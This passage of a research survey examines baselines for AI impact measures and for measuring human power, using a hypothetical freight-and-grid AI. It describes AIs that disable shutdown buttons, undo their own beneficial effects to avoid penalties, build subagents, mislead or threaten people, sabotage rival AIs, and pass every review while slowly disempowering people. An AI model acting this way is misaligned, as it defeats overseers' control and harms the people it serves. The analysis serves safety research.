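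| What the agent received besides the task reward | Interference in Sushi | Side effects in Vase | Side effects in Box | Side effects in Soko-coin (two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future-task bonus, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future-task bonus, filtered by a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filtering removed the interference without weakening the protection against side effects. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a Soko-coin grid with three boxes, so the researchers also trained a small neural network to estimate the bonus. With the network, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 acts per episode, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in the three-box grid.

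The filter works because b is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The method therefore replaces the starting-state baseline with the inaction baseline, and in deterministic worlds it creates the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline. It also makes the agent indifferent to losses it could have prevented. If the freight and grid AI had a filtered bonus based on human power, it would get no bonus for keeping that power above the level of 40 people would have had without the AI. This is a flaw only if people want the AI to protect them from others as well as from itself.

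### Maximizing human power with no baseline

A designer who wants protection from everything could drop the baseline. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI without one, whose only objective is to increase people's long-term power. By the 2020 test, this AI interferes by design, because it acts whenever acting would give people more power than doing nothing.

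One experiment tested the idea in a small grid with one robot and one person. A locked door, which the person could not open, blocked the way to the square they wanted to reach. The robot was not given this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. An AI rewarded only for staying close to the starting state would have had no incentive to open the door.

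The rest of the predicted behavior comes from mathematical analysis of simple situations and some informal reasoning. Much of it is attractive. The AI would make binding commitments about how it will respond to people, so that they can plan better. It would tend to follow social norms and divide resources fairly evenly. It would offer people many options, but not so many that they choose badly.

The AI would also ask for confirmation before carrying out orders. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 follow-up considers a person who gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1 percent. Without confirmation, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is about 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly because of the extra delay, so the AI would ask once.

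Other predictions are less welcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might withhold things that people could use to harm themselves. While doing research for people, it might gain more power than they do, because it could use findings they don't understand. And because it maximizes a total, a particular person could end up with less power than they had at deployment.

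How the AI responds to being switched off depends on how much people rely on it. In the follow-up, a person has a pause button and a destroy button, and the AI can disable either one. For most values of the model's parameters, the AI disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or they would lose too much power while it was off. An AI that a whole society depends on for freight and electricity could easily meet that last condition.

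Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are faults, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power. But the accuracy of that total depends on the AI's model of the world and of human behavior, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. The AI could then override people's decisions to give them power that they would have only in its model. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to try to break the whole approach.

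They also suggest reducing dependence by making the AI assume a small, constant risk that it will start acting at random or even working to minimize human power. The freight and grid AI would then have a reason to teach people to run both networks by hand.

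## Comparing with a world where the AI never acted, and the incentive to undo its own effects

Unlike the starting-state baseline, the inaction baseline changes over time. In a world where the AI has done nothing since deployment, people still eat their sushi, and droughts and elections still happen. For the freight and grid AI, the baseline is therefore 40, not 60.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal

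The idea goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who wrote the AI's objective as:

U = u − μ · R

The objective is again a task reward minus a weighted penalty, u − μR, where u is the task score, R is the penalty and μ (mu) is its weight. Because u has an upper limit and R does not, no task can earn enough reward to justify an unlimited impact.

The reference world comes from a thought experiment in which the signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. The AI compares its predictions for the world given X with its predictions given not-X. The gas is there only to make not-X possible, since the comparison makes no sense if the AI was certain to be turned on.

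The predictions cover millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that X makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. The facts need not matter in themselves, because Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Another version, which is closer to a measure of human power, uses a large set of utility functions meant to include roughly everything people might care about, and measures how much X changes the expected value of each.

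### Never switched on, or on and idle

Later researchers mostly replaced the blocked signal with the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, define inaction as a policy of doing nothing at every step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that this is slightly different from never deploying the AI, because an AI's presence can influence its surroundings. People who know that an AI is running might invest in it, protest against it or stop learning skills that it has, even if it never acts.

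Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to remove this influence by sealing the AI in a box, to hide whether it was active rather than to restrain it. They recognized that news that the AI had done anything at all could still get out and affect economic policy or future AI development. In that case, there might be no safe value of μ, because the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

In the world where the AI never starts, people who flip the switch and see nothing happen will probably flip it again. If they succeed a minute later, the reference world also contains the AI, and the comparison shows almost no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to ignore such later attempts.

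The two definitions differ most when people hand over something that needs constant attention. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI then does nothing, the car will probably crash. Similarly, suppose the society had dismissed its grid operators on the day the freight and grid AI took over. If the AI had then done nothing, blackouts would have followed within hours, and human power might have fallen far below 40. The figure of 40 assumes that nobody switched the AI on and people kept running both networks themselves. A company defending its AI would prefer the baseline with the blackouts, since almost any conduct looks good by comparison.

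Inactivity could also mean handing every decision back to people. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for AIs that can delegate to a human at any step. Its baseline is the expected performance of an AI that always delegates. For a power grid, this is a more sensible default than the no-op, provided somebody still knows how to make the decisions.

### Losses that cost the AI nothing

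The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the person eats the sushi in the reference world too. Chance complicates this. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot standing still in a room when a person walks in, and 10 percent of the time the person knocks over a vase. The robot should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent. A baseline that averages over both outcomes can't produce this behavior, because it treats the vase as 90 percent intact in every case. The robot would need to compare the actual world with what would have happened given the same luck, and the researchers do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

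The feature that stops the AI from interfering also allows it to stay passive. The freight and grid AI can let human power fall from 60 to 40 without penalty. A commenter on the 2020 post that Krakovna published as Vika asked whether impact measures distinguish killing someone by doing nothing from other defaults. Krakovna replied that they don't, and that if someone dies while an AI is undeployed, the death is not the AI's responsibility or part of its impact.

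This is reasonable for a measure of impact. As Marklund and colleagues note, research on side effects uses the baseline to constrain what an AI does, not to evaluate how well it performs. An AI could pass the test by doing nothing during the 20-point fall.

A measure that counts every change also penalizes help. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid heading for Earth, which people could deflect with a laser. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because the asteroid hits Earth in its reference world. Their solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each calculate one of the laser's two coordinates and plan as if the other were switched off. If Bob were off, the laser would miss no matter what Alice did, so Alice can give the correct coordinate without expecting to have any impact. Bob can do the same, and the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can observe each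 other running, so it would not suit an AI that has to work in the open for ten years.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

In return for removing interference, the inaction baseline introduces a new problem called *offsetting*, where an AI undoes the effects of its own earlier actions in order to return to its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld for studying it, Vase, has a conveyor belt like the one in Sushi, but this belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and moving costs nothing. Offsetting happens as follows:

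1. The agent pushes the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points.
2. In the reference world, where the agent does nothing, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks.
3. The actual world now contains an intact vase and the reference world a broken one, so the agent receives a penalty at every step.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the two worlds match again, and the penalties stop. The agent keeps the 50 points.

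An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty alone caused the broken vases. The table shows what agents with the inaction baseline did. In the discounted versions, states or rewards that take longer to reach count for less.

| Deviation measure | Discounted | Not discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Put the vase back | Left it off the belt |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Put the vase back | Left it off the belt |
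| Relative reachability, every change | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes left it off | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, every change | Put the vase back | Not tested |

When the measure counted every change, the agent always put the vase back, because an intact vase allows outcomes that a broken one doesn't and the measure penalizes those gains. Counting only losses helped when there was no discounting, because an agent with an intact vase can still break it later and so has lost nothing. With discounting, breaking the vase later counts as slightly worse than having it broken already, and this small loss was enough to cause offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the one partial exception, loss-only attainable utility, to the agent's learning not having settled.

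Reducing the weight of the penalty, even to 0.1, did not help either. Once the agent has collected its reward and can move without losing any, even a very small penalty makes it worthwhile to put the vase back.

Turner and colleagues found the same behavior in their version of the grid. Of their seven agents, only the two with an inaction baseline put the vase back. The starting-state baseline did not cause offsetting in either team's experiments because the vase is intact at the start.

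### Ten points to give back

The freight and grid AI has kept human power at 50, ten points above its inaction baseline of 40, the level if the AI had never acted. If its measure penalizes increases as well as decreases, the AI can remove the penalty by cutting human power to 40.

The AI would probably start by removing benefits that its task reward doesn't count, rather than by stopping all the trains, which its reward depends on. Suppose cheap night trains let villagers reach a hospital, and nobody thought to include hospital visits in the reward. Canceling those trains would bring the world closer to the baseline and barely reduce the AI's reward.

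If the measure counts only losses, the penalty is zero at 50 and stays zero down to 40, so the AI has no reason to remove the ten points or to protect them. The more good an AI has done, the more harm it can do later without a penalty. For example, if it could earn more task reward by diverting electricity from homes to its own computers, it could use up all ten points without being penalized.

A loss-only measure might also lead an AI to actively offset some of its effects, as it did in the Vase grid. A measure that covers every goal people might have includes the goal of living in a valley without trains, which is harder to achieve when trains are running. An AI that protected each goal separately would have a reason to remove some trains for the sake of anyone with that goal.

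Offsetting is not an incentive problem for an outside judge, but the uncounted ten-point drop still matters. A judge using the inaction baseline would find no disempowerment at either 50 or 40, even if the AI had deliberately caused the drop.

### When undoing is what people want

Offsetting is not always bad. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the door to get out of the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. In the inaction baseline, the agent never goes out, so the door stays shut and the vase intact. The agent can avoid a penalty for a broken vase by closing the door behind it, which offsets its earlier action of opening it. A car that speeds up and later brakes for a red light is also offsetting its earlier action.

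An agent that closes the door and an agent that puts the vase back on the belt are both responding to the incentive to undo their own effects. Krakovna and colleagues say the cases differ because opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, while saving the vase was the purpose of the other task. Lindner and colleagues generalize this into the rule that people want an AI to undo changes it made on the way to completing its task, but not the consequences of completing it.

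The calculation does not distinguish an AI's intended effects from its side effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the hypothetical example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was. Fewer deaths were the purpose of the cure, but an impact measure counts them as a difference from the baseline like any other.

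Measuring human power could partly distinguish the effects people want undone from those they want kept. Suppose the freight and grid AI dismissed the grid operators to save money, and their skills faded. People would want the AI to retrain the operators but keep the night trains to the hospital. A measure that counts only losses, and looks at each ability separately, gives the AI a reason to retrain the operators and no reason to cancel the trains. If the measure combined all abilities into a single index, the overall gain of ten points would hide the lost skills.

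Naiff and Goel think a short-term incentive to offset may be useful, but warn that reversing old changes could do severe harm because people have since made decisions based on them. If the AI closed a railway branch line nine years ago and families have built houses on the land, reopening the line would restore the reference world and destroy the houses. They discuss a compromise in which the AI plans a limited number of steps at a time and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. The AI would then have a reason to undo only its recent effects, but the penalty would not cover harm that appeared after the period ended.

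### Letting the task reward protect the results

Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline, accepting that it encourages every kind of offsetting, and using the task reward to protect the results people want. It seems fair to rely on developers to say what an AI should achieve, since they have to do that anyway, but they can't be expected to list everything it should not do.

In the Vase grid, this means replacing the single reward of 50 points with 1 point for every step the vase is intact. If the penalty for an intact vase is less than 1 point per step, the agent scores higher by not breaking it. The agent that went to the store would still close the door, because its task doesn't reward keeping the door open.

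When such a reward isn't feasible, Krakovna's post suggests restarting the baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. Once the agent has saved the vase, the new baseline is a world where the vase is already safe and the agent does nothing more, so the agent has no incentive to undo the rescue. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. An AI that received a small reward for every delivery would restart its baseline with each one, and the damage done so far would become part of the new baseline.

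One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections to relying on the task reward is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore side effects. Arbital's example of an AI asked to paint all cars pink can illustrate this. Developers might reward the AI for every hour the cars stay pink, so that it doesn't try to hide the new color from the cars' owners. The same reward might lead it to use paint containing tiny self-replicating machines that harm bystanders. In principle, developers could choose a reward that outweighs the penalty for surprising owners but not the penalty for harming bystanders. They would need a deviation measure that makes the second penalty much larger than the first, and they would have to find the right reward before deploying the AI.

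Lindner and colleagues also object that many tasks have no finished state to reward. The freight and grid AI's work never ends, so it earns reward for each delivery, and nobody could list all the good consequences of those deliveries in advance. Developers could cover them all by rewarding the AI for human power itself, but the AI would then have a reason to interfere whenever interfering raised human power, which the inaction baseline was supposed to prevent.

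Their remaining objection is that the remedy can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent that has collected 50 points and can gain no more has no reason to resist being switched off. An agent that earns a point for every step the vase stays intact would lose future points, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. This matters most for AIs with tasks that end. The freight and grid AI already receives reward continuously, so it would have this incentive even without the remedy.

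Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem and that researchers need a new baseline that allows desirable offsetting but prevents the undesirable kind.

Arbital considers changing the penalty instead, by exempting everything that follows from completing the task. The owners' surprise would then not be penalized, but neither would the spread of the self-copying paint, since both follow from the cars being pink. Another idea is to exempt only consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Almost any method of painting cars pink surprises their owners, and very few methods harm bystanders. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear plant, people want as little radiation as possible, not the amount that a typical shutdown releases. Arbital more modestly suggests having the AI report a plan's largest expected effects to its operators, who would decide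 which to allow.

### How people react to the AI

Many of an AI's effects on human power come about through people's own decisions. Suppose the freight and grid AI is so reliable that young people stop training as grid operators, and voters close the training college. If the AI had never acted, the college would still be open. Whoever calculates the baseline has to decide whether the closure counts as an effect of the AI.

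The inaction baseline, as usually defined, is a world in which people behave as they would have if the AI had done nothing, so everything they do differently because of the AI adds to its impact. An AI trying to minimize this impact has a reason to keep people behaving as they would have without it. It might campaign to keep the college open, or mislead students about their job prospects so that they enroll. Arbital describes an extreme case, in which an AI alters its own programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had done nothing.

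Measuring what people can do, instead of what they do, removes some of this pressure. If cheap freight leads a farmer to switch from wheat to grapes, the farmer's behavior has changed, but the farmer can still grow wheat. Forcing students into the college would count against the AI because it would take away their other options. The closed college is a harder case because people freely chose to close it, but they have still lost the ability to run the grid.

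The alternative is to ignore human reactions. One way is to build a reference world in which the AI does nothing but everyone else acts exactly as they did in reality. Voters close the college in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for the closure. However, some human actions make no sense if the AI did nothing. Suppose the AI moves a vase within someone's reach and that person smashes it. In the reference world, the same swing of the arm misses the vase, which stays intact, so the AI is still blamed for the person's decision.

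Even if developers solved that problem, an AI that isn't penalized for human reactions can still reduce human power by influencing what people do. To make itself harder to replace, it could persuade voters to close the college or threaten an official into signing the order, and the resulting loss of power would count as the people's own doing.

One compromise is to count reactions that the AI obtained through threats or deception and ignore those that people chose freely. Developers would then have to specify which kinds of influence are legitimate. Impact measures were meant to avoid such value judgments, and persuasion by a very capable AI would often be hard to classify.

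A similar difficulty arises in research on changing preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences shift over time, partly because of the AI they use. It compares eight ways of defining what an aligned AI should do for them. Each either tends to let the AI influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too risk-averse.

A judge can calculate human power both with and without people's reactions to the AI and report both figures, while an AI's objective has to use one. But reporting only the figure that ignores reactions would miss most of what worries researchers about gradual disempowerment, because in their scenarios people and institutions hand over much of their power themselves.

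## Comparing each action with doing nothing, and losses that build up unnoticed

Under the inaction baseline, the actual and reference worlds diverge for as long as the AI keeps acting, which gives it a continuing reason to undo what it has done. Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline removes this reason by restarting the comparison at every step, so the reference world includes everything the AI did before its latest action.

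### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues used this baseline in attainable utility preservation, their method of penalizing an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of extra goals. For an action a in state s:

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all extra goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected total score for goal i if the agent takes action a now and then does whatever suits that goal best. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op (doing nothing). The agent's total reward is:

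R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the task reward, λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty, and scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the extra goals. Suppose the agent could score 10 and 30 on two extra goals after doing nothing. An action that changes these scores to 12 and 20 has a penalty of 2 + 10 = 12. Dividing by the scale of 40 gives 0.3, and with the default λ of 0.67, the penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2 points.

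In most of the test grids, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. It could then score nothing on any extra goal, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ, and agents with a λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest that developers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too bold.

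The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because it penalizes the agent for each effect only once. In the Vase grid, the agent receives a penalty when it pushes the vase off the belt, since the vase would have stayed on the belt if the agent had done nothing. At the next step, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so doing nothing brings no penalty. Putting the vase back would bring a new one. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with the stepwise baseline left the vase off the belt under every deviation measure.

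People's reactions also become part of the reference world. If voters close the training college because the freight and grid AI is so reliable, the next comparison starts from a world where the college is closed. The AI then has no reason to reopen the college or to mislead students about their job prospects. The AI is penalized for the closure only if it predicted, when it acted, that the closure would follow.

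### Predicting delayed effects

Comparing an action with doing nothing over a single step misses any harm that takes longer to appear. Krakovna (2020, posting as Vika) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is still intact in the air. From then on, it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the reference world also contains a broken vase and the agent is not penalized for breaking it.

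The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen from a given state if the agent does nothing further. The agent compares two rollouts, one from the state where it has let go of the vase and one from the state where it is still holding it. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty for the break when it lets go.

Turner and colleagues use the example of an agent that someone will switch off unless it disables the switch within two steps to show how much a rollout can matter. The agent's only extra goal gives it 1 point for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the one-step penalty is only 1. In a rollout, the agent keeps doing nothing and someone switches it off, so the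 penalty for disabling the switch is close to 250.

Their experiments support this. The version of the agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one that combined rollouts, the stepwise baseline and a penalty on every change behaved well in all five grids.

A rollout also has to be long enough. Turner and colleagues' agents looked nine steps ahead and compared the two predictions at the last step, which misses anything later. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps:

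rollout value(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γ · V(s₁) + γ² · V(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the state s itself, s₁ is the state after one step of doing nothing, and so on. V is the agent's ability to achieve a given goal from each state, and γ is a discount factor. The formula has no cutoff, but it gives little weight to distant losses. With a γ of 0.99, a permanent loss that begins 500 steps from now counts for less than 1 percent of one that begins today. If the freight and grid AI made decisions every hour, the loss of skills as operators retired over thirty years would count for almost nothing.

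### Running the red light

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed harm in advance, but afterwards it has no reason to prevent the harm. Krakovna's post illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless it does something else. A pedestrian is crossing ahead of it at a red light.

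1. The car considers accelerating. The rollout predicts that if it accelerates and then does nothing, it will hit the pedestrian, so it pays a penalty for the collision when it sets off.
2. As the car approaches the light, the collision has become what happens by default. Driving on costs nothing more.
3. Braking would be a departure from the default, and the car would probably have to pay for it. So it runs the light.

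The rollout assumes that the car does nothing after accelerating, so a car that plans to brake gets the same penalty as one that doesn't. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't solve this. If the penalty outweighs the reward for arriving, the car never sets off, and if it doesn't, the car takes the penalty and drives on. Under the inaction baseline, the car would have a reason to brake, because the baseline is a world where it never left and the pedestrian is unharmed. The stepwise baseline removes this useful kind of offsetting along with the harmful kind.

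Stuart Armstrong, coauthor of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, commented that the example shows a need to tell the AI more about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a startled pigeon is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should account for that difference, because killing a pedestrian removes more options than making a pigeon fly. The baseline is meant to give the AI a reason to undo either effect, and the stepwise baseline fails to provide one.

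Suppose the freight and grid AI dismisses the human grid operators and is penalized that day for the predicted loss of their skills. For the next ten years, the reference world includes the fading of those skills, so the AI has no reason to retrain anyone, even while retraining would be cheap. A judge using the stepwise baseline would find one harmful decision followed by ten years without fault.

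### When doing nothing means a crash

If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing would therefore give it no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. Naiff and Goel extend this concern to any task that people cannot safely interrupt.

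Running a power grid is one of these tasks, since supply has to match demand at every moment. If a minute of inaction would cause a blackout, an AI with a loss-only measure could, without penalty, take anything from people that a blackout would also take. A measure that counts every change would instead penalize the AI for each adjustment that keeps the power on. A commenter under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post on the limits of this baseline, describes the same fault in the car, which is penalized each time it turns the wheel to stay on the road.

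Developers could replace the no-op with a more sensible default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to define one that works for every task. Turner suggested in a comment on Krakovna's post that developers could train a "dumber" policy to supply the default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares each action with a safe default fixed in advance, which is the available action that serves the same intention while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. For a grid, that might mean repeating yesterday's schedule. Such defaults avoid the blackout, but whoever writes them also decides which losses count against the AI.

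### Passing every review for fifty years

Suppose another society, also with a human power of 60, reviews its AI once a year. The reviewers compare human power at the end of the year with what it would have been if the AI had done nothing that year, and they tolerate a loss of up to 5 percent. Every year, the AI leaves human power 3 percent below that level. For simplicity, assume that human power would have stayed the same over a year in which the AI did nothing.

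| Year | Human power if the AI had idled that year | Actual human power | Loss found by the review | Loss compared with idling since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 45.6 | 44.2 | 3% | 26% |
| 25 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 3% | 53% |
| 50 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 3% | 78% |

The AI passes all fifty reviews while human power falls to about 13 (60 × 0.97⁵⁰). Each review starts from the level left by earlier losses, so the measured loss never exceeds 3 percent. The yearly loss shrinks from 1.8 points in the first year to 0.4 points in the fiftieth. With the inaction baseline and the same tolerance, the AI would have failed in its second year.

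Reviewing the AI more often makes this worse if the tolerance stays the same. An AI that acts once a second could cause the same decline by removing about a billionth of people's power with each action. Longer rollouts don't help, because they predict the delayed effects of a single action, while this harm accumulates over many actions.

The losses go unpenalized because of the tolerance. Without it, the penalty would apply to every loss, and over fifty years the losses would add up to the full 47 points. But the AI would still accept each small loss whenever that year's task reward was worth more, and its objective would give no more weight to protecting human power as that power approached 13. Oberman avoids the shifting reference by measuring each loss against what the person could attain at the start. Hybrid baselines restart the comparison less often.

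### Paying to give up options

Armstrong also commented that the red-light example shows that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's current preferences conflict with its later ones. Such an agent may restrict its own future choices, even if it has to give something up to do so.

In his post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot on a grid earns its task reward by stepping on a blue button, and its one extra goal is to reach a red button. The penalty applies when the robot becomes able to reach the red button sooner. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour to avoid the penalty.

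Now suppose the robot can first make itself unable to turn while walking. It can then take the short route without penalty, because it can no longer turn toward the red button as it passes. The robot never intended to go to the red button, so it has given up nothing it wanted and avoided a penalty meant to constrain it.

This example uses the inaction baseline, so that baseline has the fault as well as the stepwise one. The starting-state baseline has it too, because nothing in the grid moves unless a robot moves it, which makes the two baselines the same here. Armstrong attributes the fault to the measure. When a penalty depends on what an agent could do in the future, the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting what it could do. Sometimes people would welcome this, for example if an AI permanently gave up a dangerous ability to do a narrow job. But the robot in the grid restricts itself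 only so that it can take a route that the penalty would otherwise deter.

### Building a second agent

An AI can also avoid the penalty by having another agent do its task. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing is never penalized, so an AI could build a second agent with the same task and then stay idle forever. Its penalty would be zero whatever the second agent did.

Building the second robot is the only step that could incur a penalty, and Armstrong's post describes how to avoid that too. The original robot assembles the new one from parts lying nearby and programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns, the original robot could still walk straight to the red button, so its attainable utility has not changed and it incurs no penalty. After that, the original robot does nothing, and the new one is unconstrained.

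Rollouts close part of this loophole. If the AI actually stays idle after building the second agent, a long enough rollout predicts what that agent will do. The commenter who raised the problem of steering argued that developers could also choose extra goals so that any second agent would affect at least one of them. The reply under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* was that the penalty for building the agent might still be lower than for any other useful plan, since an intelligent second agent could control its effects very precisely. On the winding road, the AI has a further reason to build a driver, because it would be penalized only once instead of at every bend as it steered the car itself.

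With rollouts, the stepwise baseline in effect becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the AI builds the second agent. According to *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the AI can still escape limits on gaining ability, but not limits on losing it. The measure counts only what the AI itself could do, so it leaves out abilities that only the second agent has. The AI must give up some control to benefit, because being able to order the second agent to the red button would count as the AI's own ability. Naiff and Goel consider such restrictions too loose to stop an AI from gaining power.

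A rule against AIs building second agents would have to define "second agent", which is hard to do. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling toward the blue button would serve the robot just as well as another robot. Similarly, the freight and grid AI might use a trading program that it sets up and then leaves alone.

### If the measure is human power

Measuring human power instead of the AI's own ability does not solve the red-light and winding-road problems or prevent the losses that build up over fifty years. These arise with any measure, because they come from restarting the comparison at every step and from using inaction as the default.

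Under a measure of human power, time inconsistency should mostly disappear. A robot that makes itself unable to turn changes what it can do but not what people can do, so it gains nothing. The exception is an AI that people depend on. Suppose the freight and grid AI dismantles a backup power station. It is penalized once for the loss, but from then on its doing nothing would leave people worse off than it would have before, so the AI could take more from them without penalty.

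*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* considers how a second agent affects measures that, like human power, are not defined by the AI's own abilities. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, a second agent defeats these measures too, because an idle AI still receives no penalty. Under the inaction baseline, a second agent makes no difference, because the measure counts a change regardless of who causes it. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the AI for the losses it can predict when it builds the second agent, but afterwards, as with the red light, the AI has no reason to stop the second agent from causing them.

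These advantages depend on measuring what people can bring about through their own actions. Yang and colleagues warn that an assistant can weaken a bystander's influence while every state of the world stays reachable, because other agents can still bring those states about. Checking only which outcomes are still possible would not detect this loss.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still compares each action with a default action but changes what is compared. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* makes the stepwise comparison from both the agent's position and another person's. In its gridworlds, an agent has to reach a goal, and in some of them a person is trapped in a vat. Smashing the vat frees the person but does irreversible damage. From its own position, the agent receives a penalty for any loss of ability compared with doing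 nothing. It also estimates how well someone in the other person's position could do, and receives a reward for gains and a penalty for losses.

The agent rescued the trapped person at most 0.3 percent of the time with only the penalty for its own losses, and at least 99.5 percent of the time with both terms. With both terms, it also still avoided smashing vats needlessly when nobody was trapped. This is a step toward measuring people's ability, but the agent estimates this from its own experience in the grid, so the method would work less well for people whose abilities differ from the AI's.

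*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* redefines inaction. In its single-step version, the no-op is an imaginary action that leaves the whole world frozen, so the penalty compares the world after an action with the world just before it, which is the current-state baseline. In a changing world, the AI would also be penalized for changes it did not cause.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from a group of evaluators, and adjusts the weight of the penalty after each step to keep the long-run average loss at or below a chosen target. This limits the average loss but not the total. If the loss at each step were the share of human power removed that year, the AI that took human power from 60 to 13 would have met a 5 percent target throughout.

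## Comparing with a future without the AI when other AIs exist

In both the inaction and stepwise baselines, one AI does nothing while the rest of the world, which now includes other AIs, carries on. Several developers have models of similar ability, so a customer who could not buy one of them would probably buy another. A future "without the AI" could be one in which rival systems do much the same work, or one in which nobody has advanced AI.

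### Which AI to remove

In the freight and grid example, human power is 50, compared with 40 in the inaction baseline and 65 in the no-AI baseline. A judge could also use a baseline without anything this AI's developer has built. Suppose some of the rivals come from the same developer, and human power would be 52 without any of its systems.

| Missing from the reference world | Human power there | Actual power (50) minus reference |
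|---|---|---|
| This AI only | 40 | +10 |
| All of its developer's AIs | 52 | −2 |
| All advanced AI | 65 | −15 |

Compared with a future that lacks only this AI, the AI has protected people, but compared with a future that lacks everything its developer made, the developer has slightly disempowered them. The second comparison would suit a regulator deciding whether to license the company rather than a single system.

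Removing one AI at a time gives every developer the same excuse, that its rivals would have done worse. If each developer compares the actual world with one where only its own AI is missing, they might all report a benefit, even though human power is 15 points lower than it would have been without any of their AIs.

If the baseline is a world without any advanced AI, an AI can't be excused on the grounds that another AI would have disempowered humanity anyway. But someone has to decide what counts as advanced AI. A world without chatbots might still have automated trading, spam filters and airline pricing software. Each of these affects what people can do, so the result of the comparison depends on which of them the judge counts as advanced AI.

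Using the no-AI baseline in an AI's objective would push it to fight other AIs. The freight and grid AI would be penalized for all 15 missing points, including any that its rivals took, and it could not recover those just by behaving well itself. It would have a reason to sabotage its rivals, buy up the chips they need or persuade governments to ban them.

Unlike the starting-state baseline, the no-AI baseline gives the AI no reason to resist droughts and elections, because these also happen in a world without AI. But it still gives the AI a reason to resist anything people choose to do with other AIs. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, and another AI finds a cure for malaria, the AI has a reason to keep the cure from people. If several AIs had this objective, each would have a reason to disable all the others.

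Some people might want an AI that holds back dangerous rival AIs. To do so reliably, it would need enough power to control every other AI, and people would then depend on that one AI's good behavior.

### When people are doomed with the AI off

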